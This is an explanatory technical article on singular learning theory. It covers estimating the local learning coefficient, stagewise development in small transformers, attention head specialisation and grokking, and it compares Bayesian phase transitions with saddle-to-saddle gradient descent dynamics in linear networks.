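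Batch noise causes a different error in an estimator that Imai proposed in 2019. The estimator multiplies the variance of the loss along the sampled path by (nβ)², which at low temperature also gives λ and needs no reference loss. But the loss on a small batch varies even when the parameters stay fixed, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies that variation. In one of Cai's tests on the loss x², where λ is 1/2, noise raised the estimate to 6.8. Cai's correction evaluates each sampled parameter setting on several fresh batches, measures the variance of the loss at that setting, and subtracts it from the total. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 that the sampler's finite step size should produce.

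On the MNIST networks, the correction reversed the trend late in training. Between the 40th and 100th passes, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at the 40th pass. The corrected curve fell and then rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and spring stiffness, but this pattern disappeared when Cai removed the part of the fluctuation explained by a linear slope. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic that depends on the scale of the spring rather than as an LLC.

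The standard estimator averages losses instead of squaring their deviations, so batch noise makes it less precise but doesn't inflate it in this way. The studies of transformers and grokking below use the standard estimator, so the slope and the spring are larger concerns for them than batch noise.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers. One is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns in-context linear regression, in which each input contains example pairs from a new linear function and the network predicts the next value. They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it was briefly flat, which divided each run into five stages.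 They then looked for changes in each network's behavior and internal computations.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | forms induction heads |
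| Regression | 0–1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples in its input |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalisation weights go to zero |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on the previous-token heads from the stage before. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage of each run.

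The stages cover the whole run, so every change falls in one of them, and a list of changes by stage is weak evidence that the boundaries mean anything. The timing of some changes is more informative. The language model came closest to predicting from the current token alone around the first boundary, and the regression model's predictions shrank to almost zero shortly after its first boundary. Runs from other random seeds divided in a similar way. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries. The timing fits less well for the induction circuit, whose heads began to pass information to each other during the second stage, well before the LLC curve marked a stage for them.

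The LLC always rose in the toy model of superposition, but it fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth stages. Those two regression stages lasted 280,000 steps in total, and performance on typical regression inputs kept improving throughout, so the usual trade-off between loss and complexity doesn't account for this part of training. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the falling normalisation weights explain some of the decrease, because smaller weights leave the output insensitive to many other parameters. They describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

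They also applied the estimator to checkpoints that were not minima, and reported that the estimates were stable when the spring pulling the sampler toward the checkpoint was strong enough. This stability shows that the sampler stayed near the checkpoint. A strong spring can keep it there even when the loss slopes at the checkpoint, so a stable estimate isn't necessarily a learning coefficient.

### Individual attention heads

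An estimate for a whole network combines many changes that happen at once. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) separated these changes in the same two-layer language model by letting the sampler move only one attention head's weights and holding all other weights fixed. They could also replace the training text with other data, such as computer code, to measure how much a head's weights mattered for that data.

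The curves for different heads started out alike and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their curves, and the groups matched the types that Wang and colleagues had assigned from the heads' behaviour. These types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which help predict common short sequences. In the second layer, heads with a high final LLC had memorised more sequences than heads with a low one, which followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

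Wang and colleagues also predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, because code repeats names and syntax, and that multigram heads would have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads ended training with nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Switching that head off did the most damage on patterns with punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialised in code. This is stronger evidence than a match in timing, because a separate experiment confirmed a difference between the heads that was first found in the LLC estimates.

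Wang and colleagues also measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple multigrams. During the third stage, the LLC began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer while it rose for heads in the second. They take this as a sign that the first-layer heads stopped encoding some simple patterns and began to encode more complex ones jointly with the second layer. This change could partly explain the so far unexplained fall in the whole network's LLC during that stage, though the two measurements use different data.

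They say that checkpoints during training are unlikely to be minima and that the true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so they trust the order of two heads' estimates but not their exact size. The deep linear network benchmark gives some support for this, particularly with the better samplers.

### A general solution that gives way to memorising

Carroll and colleagues use the LLC to explain why one solution replaces another. They train two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs from one linear function, or "task", and the inputs have eight dimensions. Each network trains on between 1 and 32,768 different tasks, except one that gets a new task for every sequence. A network can either learn a general method that works for any task or memorise the tasks in its training set.

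With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first falls towards that of the general method, then rises again as the network specialises. Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 inputs, which gives 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. The two directions in which these numbers varied most across all the runs account for 27.5% of the variance, and one of them roughly separates the general method from memorising. A network trained on few tasks moves straight to the memorising solution, but as the number of tasks increases, its path bends further towards the general method before turning away.

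They explain the bend with the crossing condition. The simpler general method should prevail for a while, unless there are so few tasks that memorising them has both lower loss and lower λ. They could check two predictions of this explanation without a theory of timing. As the number of tasks grows, the loss gap should shrink, and the LLC of the memorising solution should rise until it exceeds that of the general solution.

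The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the general solution's LLC at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, whereas it should have kept rising if the explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may have memorised the tasks only approximately.

The LLC estimates come only from fully trained networks. The value for the general solution comes from networks trained on very many tasks, not from a network trained on, say, 64 tasks as it passes near that solution. The two values could differ because the LLC depends on the data as well as the parameters. With 64 tasks, the general solution may not be a minimum, since specialising always lowers the loss a little. If there is a downhill path out of it, it has no LLC in the strict sense, and the network may just slow down there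 before continuing. The measurements therefore support the claim that memorising becomes the more complex option at the right number of tasks, but they do not test whether a competition between loss and λ determines when the change happens.

### Grokking

In grokking, the order is reversed. The network memorises first and finds the general solution much later, with almost the same training loss. The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues describe does not cover this change, because complexity should fall rather than rise. They note that the Bayesian theory can still describe it if the smaller terms in the free energy differ.

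*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. In the main experiment, p is 53 and the network trains on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. The network has one hidden layer of K = 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. The paper derives the LLC in closed form for such networks.

The derivation counts the independent ways to change the function. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so a unit contributes 3p − 1 independent directions instead of 3p. If the units do not duplicate each other's work, the LLC of a general solution is half the total:

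λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, the paper assumes that the incoming weights have hardly moved and that the network fits the data by adjusting its outgoing weights. Under this assumption, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 for the general solution and a range of about 2,783 to 27,136 for the memorising one. Taken at face value, these values are the opposite of the paper's account, in which grokking leads from a higher LLC to a lower one. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula leaves out the incoming weights, which the estimator varies. The value for the general solution is too high for this network, because the task has only 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each. At most 148,877 independent changes can therefore affect the loss at the kind of smooth minimum the formula assumes, which caps λ at half that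 number, about 74,400.

The paper presents its late formula as a reference value and allows that trained networks may effectively use fewer units. The general solution's LLC would fall below the top of the memorising range only if it used at most 343 of the 1,024 units, and below the bottom only if it used at most 35. The LLC measured at the end of training grew in proportion to the network's width, so the number of units in use would also have to grow with width.

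The evidence for a move to lower λ is therefore the curve of LLC estimates. Averaged over 100 random seeds, training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed. The LLC estimates reflected the onset of generalisation even though they were computed only from training examples. The same pattern appeared with other primes, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

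It is less clear how closely the curve reflects the true λ. The experiments set nβ to 30, whereas the standard choice for about 1,120 training examples would be 160. Each direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it is, and with the paper's γ of 5 it needs a curvature of about 1/6 to add half that much. Flatter directions contribute in proportion to their curvature, which may be why an independent estimate of the total curvature followed the LLC closely until generalisation was complete. After that, the total curvature rose while the LLC kept falling. The paper suggests that weight decay kept simplifying the network while the directions still in use became steeper. The two measures can diverge in this way because the contribution of each direction to the LLC is limited. The paper treats the size of its estimates as meaningful only up to a scale factor that depends on the estimator.

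The paper uses λ only to rank the two solutions and attributes the timing of the change to the optimiser. In the experiments, a higher learning rate shortened the delay and lowered the peak LLC. The paper calls its explanation of this result an interpretation, not a derivation of how SGD behaves.

The ranking by λ also applies only to the training loss. On the full set of pairs, a memorising network makes many errors, so its loss is far from the minimum. If the number of training pairs increased, the solution that memorised the old pairs would lose posterior mass mainly because of the term nL, which would grow much faster than any difference in λ log n. A Bayesian transition to the general solution as n grows would therefore be a different kind of change from the one during training, even if both ended at the same solution.

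### Comparing the curves with the posterior

Showing that a posterior changes phase requires comparing its mass in at least two regions at several sample sizes n. The LLC estimator cannot do this, because the penalty that keeps the sampler near a checkpoint also keeps it out of other regions. The sample size enters only through nβ, which the experimenter sets. An LLC curve is plotted against training time, and each point describes the geometry around the parameters that one SGD run had reached by then.

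The crossing condition can be solved for n using the losses and LLCs of two checkpoints only if both checkpoints are minima and the LLC estimates are accurate in size as well as in order. Suppose the later checkpoint's loss is lower by 0.01 and the constants are equal. If its LLC is higher by 20, the crossing is near n = 19,800, and if it is higher by 40, the crossing is near n = 42,600. Overestimating the LLC difference by a factor of two therefore more than doubles the computed n, and uncertainty about the constants is a further source of error.

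The LLC also depends on training choices that do not affect the posterior. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum led to a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to about zero in most runs. LLC estimates can therefore help to explain why an optimiser reaches one solution rather than another that fits equally well, which the posterior alone does not determine.

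None of the three transformer studies sampled a posterior at different dataset sizes. *Phase Transitions in Attention* came closer for a single attention head by comparing networks trained on 14 dataset sizes with a Bayesian prediction, but it examined only the end of training, not the stages before it. For the two-layer language model, a first step would be to train copies to convergence on datasets of very different sizes. If copies trained on the smallest datasets predicted from the current token alone, and those trained on larger ones also learned common sequences and then formed induction heads, the stages would at least appear in the same order with increasing dataset size as they do during training. Testing whether the posterior itself changes phase in that order would still require a sampler that can move between the solutions.

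## Could gradient descent produce the same stages without any Bayesian mechanism?

Gradient descent can learn in stages without noise or anything that resembles a posterior. The clearest case is the deep linear network. If training starts from small weights, gradient descent passes close to a series of saddles in the loss and learns one more part of the task each time, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Baldi and Hornik described the hierarchy of these saddles for a two-layer linear network in 1989, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training dynamics exactly in 2013.

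### One component at a time

A linear network has to learn a target matrix. Any matrix splits into components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength s, its singular value. Suppose the inputs have unit variance in every direction, the loss is half the squared error, and the layers already line up with the target's directions. Each component then trains separately, like the function abx with the target sx. If a and b start out equal, their product w = ab follows

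dw/dt = 2w(s − w),

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. While w is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has half learned the component:

t = log(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s).

The starting value w₀ is the square of the initial weight, so the wait is roughly log(1/initial weight) divided by s. The formula contains no prior, posterior or sample size.

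The point a = b = 0 is a saddle because increasing a and b together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. A network that starts exactly there never leaves, and one that starts nearby takes a long time to leave.

The table applies the formula, with a learning rate of 0.005, to a target with strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The values in the λ column are for two layers of 12 × 12 weights.

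| Components learned | Loss on the plateau | λ for a target of that rank | Next component half learned, initial weights 0.001 | Next component half learned, initial weights 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.825 | 54 | step 1,380 | step 2,760 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 57 | step 1,920 | step 3,900 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 59.5 | step 3,220 | step 6,680 |
| 3 | 0 | 62 | – | – |

A component takes a time of 2.2/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, or 440 steps for the strongest, whatever the initial weights. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but not the drops. With initial weights of 0.001, the second drop begins almost as soon as the first ends, but with weights of 0.000001, about 600 steps of nearly flat loss separate them.

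Real networks start with random weights that are not aligned with the target. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that this changes little when the initial weights are very small. The network's directions turn towards those of the target within a fixed time, while the loss stays at its initial value. The components then grow, strongest first, at times that match the formula above to leading order. The proof assumes that one layer starts at zero and the other starts with random orthogonal columns.

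The stages disappear in a very large network whose target has many components of closely spaced strengths, because the separate drops merge into one continuous decline. Discrete stages therefore require gaps between the strengths as well as small initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) explains that training with large initial weights does not start near a saddle. The paper conjectures the full path through saddles of increasing rank for linear networks of any depth, and supports the conjecture with numerical experiments.

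### Why the learning coefficient rises too

The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero components, so each stage raises the rank of the network's function by one. The LLC tends to rise with the rank. If the network does not use some hidden direction, one layer's weights along that direction can take any value as long as the other layer's are zero. Learning a component removes some of this freedom, because changing either layer's weights then changes the output unless the other layer's weights compensate.

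The values of λ in the table come from the exact formula that Hitchcock and Hoogland used to test samplers. For a target of zero and two square layers of even width d, the formula reduces to 3d²/8, which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) also quotes. With a single weight in each layer, λ is 1/2 whether or not the target is zero, so the rise appears only in wider networks.

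We would therefore expect a staircase of falling loss and rising LLC, like the one in the toy model of superposition, from either noiseless gradient descent in a linear network or a series of Bayesian phase transitions. Observing the staircase does not favour either account.

Each λ in the table is the value for a target of that rank, for which the plateau would be a minimum. During training on the full target, the plateaus are saddles, and λ has no agreed definition at a saddle.

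### Beyond linear networks

The toy model and transformers are not linear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the account to networks of rectified linear units, convolutional networks and attention. They prove two general facts:

- A critical point of a narrow network is also a critical point of a wider one, for instance if the extra unit has zero weights. It is often a saddle there, because the extra unit could lower the loss.
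- Noiseless gradient descent cannot leave the invariant sets described earlier, on which a wide network behaves like a narrower one.

Gradient descent can therefore move from a saddle that uses one unit to one that uses two, and so on. These two facts show that such paths exist, but not that training follows them. To argue that training does follow them, Zhang and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments in two-layer networks, and they find two mechanisms.

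Linear networks learn in stages because they learn stronger components of the data faster. When a network's units are quadratic in their incoming weights, the stages come instead from differences in the units' random starting weights. Near zero, a unit's weights grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size, so the time before the unit takes off is inversely proportional to their initial size. A unit that starts at 0.002 takes off in half the time of one that starts at 0.001. In a linear network, the same doubling shortens the wait for a component of strength 1 by only about a tenth.

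The account is less well established for large networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says it applies best to early learning and simple settings, and points to work that explains grokking as a high-dimensional phase transition instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that the link between saddles and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. It also describes a third possibility, from a controlled study in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced a sharp change in the whole network. A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't prove that the network has just left a saddle.

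### What noise adds

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* tests how much of this account still holds when training uses random batches. Most of its experiments use the target strengths in the table above, 12 × 12 layers, a batch size of one, and fresh data at every step. Its theory assumes that the layers stay aligned with the target and balanced in size. These assumptions held only approximately in the experiments, and the layers were least aligned with the target while the network was learning a component.

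In a six-layer network with a target of five components, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer. The continuous-time model of the noise matched SGD's learning order more closely than its speed. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the components, while the simulated model took 30.

The final strength of each component depends on whether the labels contain errors. Without label errors, theory predicts that each strength settles at exactly s, as with noiseless gradient descent, and the final strengths in the SGD runs were sharply peaked at that value. A posterior based on a finite number of examples, however, would still have some spread.

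With label errors of variance σ², the learned strength keeps fluctuating around a value close to s. For two layers, the predicted variance is ησ²s/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The experiment with label errors also produced a roughly Gaussian spread, although according to the paper this spread would probably shrink to a point eventually.

Matching this spread to a posterior would require a different sample size for each component. After n examples, the posterior variance of each learned component is about σ²/n, whatever its strength. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of one, SGD matches that variance at n = 200 for a component of strength 1, but at n = 500 for a component of strength 0.4.

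### The case for compatibility

Chen and colleagues knew of the work on linear networks and do not present their theory as a replacement for it. They point out that without its nonlinearity, the toy model of superposition reduces to a problem whose saddles researchers had long understood. They think singular learning theory may provide a theoretical basis for the idea that training moves from simple solutions to complex ones. They say that work on linear networks usually defines complexity differently for each problem, whereas the LLC applies to any network.

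They also argue that the same critical points shape both processes. On this view, the two accounts describe different consequences of the same loss landscape. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* takes a similarly practical approach, modelling training as an idealised Bayesian process and testing the resulting predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

This reply shows that both accounts can be true, but it gives the posterior no role in moving a network off a plateau. In the linear case, the slope of the loss alone moves the network off, and the equation above also gives the waiting time, which the Bayesian theory does not. The LLC could still be a useful measure of complexity in networks where rank has no clear meaning, even if Bayesian phase transitions do not cause the stages.

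### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts predict that stronger components come first, so the order of the stages cannot distinguish them. The table lists changes that could distinguish them. Its Bayesian column describes how the posterior behaves and assumes that training follows the posterior.

| Change | Noiseless descent past saddles | Bayesian phase transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights ten times smaller | A component of strength s arrives later by 2.3/s | No effect |
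| Noisier batches | Stages do not need noise | If noise acts as a temperature, the favoured phase can change |
| More training examples | Real components arrive at nearly the same step | More components become worth their added complexity |
| A component half as strong | Wait roughly doubles | Number of examples needed roughly quadruples |
| Two solutions with equal loss | No movement between them | The solution with lower λ gains probability |

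Martin and colleagues varied the initial scale in simulations with 500-dimensional inputs, and divided training time by the logarithm of one over the squared initial scale. The loss curves then moved towards a single curve as the initial scale shrank, which strongly supports the saddle account in linear networks. The dependence on initial scale may be weaker with batch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites a 2024 result that SGD in linear networks depends less on its starting point than noiseless descent does.

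The same paper varied the learning rate and the batch size, but in those sweeps it measured the peak size of the noise, not the timing of the stages. It also cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on convolutional networks and transformers trained on fresh data. Networks that switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as networks with low noise throughout. If the early noise had moved training into a different phase, the solutions should have differed. In the toy model, however, a higher learning rate seemed to produce more 6-gons, so noise or step size matters in some networks.

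The size of the dataset affects noiseless descent in a linear network only through the strengths and directions of the components that the data imply. With 1,000 examples and label errors of variance 1, each real strength is uncertain by about 0.03, which shifts when the network learns the weakest component in the first table by about 8%. The label errors also create spurious components with strengths of up to about 0.19. Starting from weights of 0.001, the network half learns the strongest of these near step 6,400, long after the real ones. With 4,000 examples, this happens near step 12,000, while the timing of the real components hardly changes. Dataset size also has little effect on the batch noise. For batches of 20, drawing from 1,000 examples instead of unlimited data lowers the noise variance by about 2%.

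The posterior depends on dataset size much more directly. A component is distinguishable from zero only when its strength s is several times the sampling error, σ/√n, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/s². For the strengths in the first table, the weakest component needs about six times as many examples as the strongest, but only 2.3 times as many training steps. The attention experiments support the Bayesian account of where training ends, but they did not test the stages within a run.

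Gradient descent without noise stops wherever the gradient is zero, so something else must cause any drift between solutions of equal loss, but that cause need not be Bayesian. Weight decay adds its own term to the gradient, which complicates the evidence from grokking. Langevin noise and label errors can both push parameters along a valley of equal loss.

A result by Wang and Jacot (2023) on linear networks with weight decay counts against treating SGD as a posterior sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* reports their finding that SGD noise can move a network from higher rank to lower rank but not back, whereas Langevin noise can do both. A posterior sampler has to keep returning to every region that holds some of the probability, so it could not be limited to moving one way between regions that do.

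Researchers could test the first prediction in the toy model with little compute. Chen and colleagues started their runs at a square with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the parameters. Researchers could repeat this with noise of 0.001 and 0.0001, training on the full dataset at every step to remove batch noise. If the square is an ordinary saddle, each tenfold reduction should lengthen the first plateau by about the same number of steps, even though the posterior would be identical in all these runs. Repeating the runs with several dataset sizes n would show whether the plateaus also depend on n.
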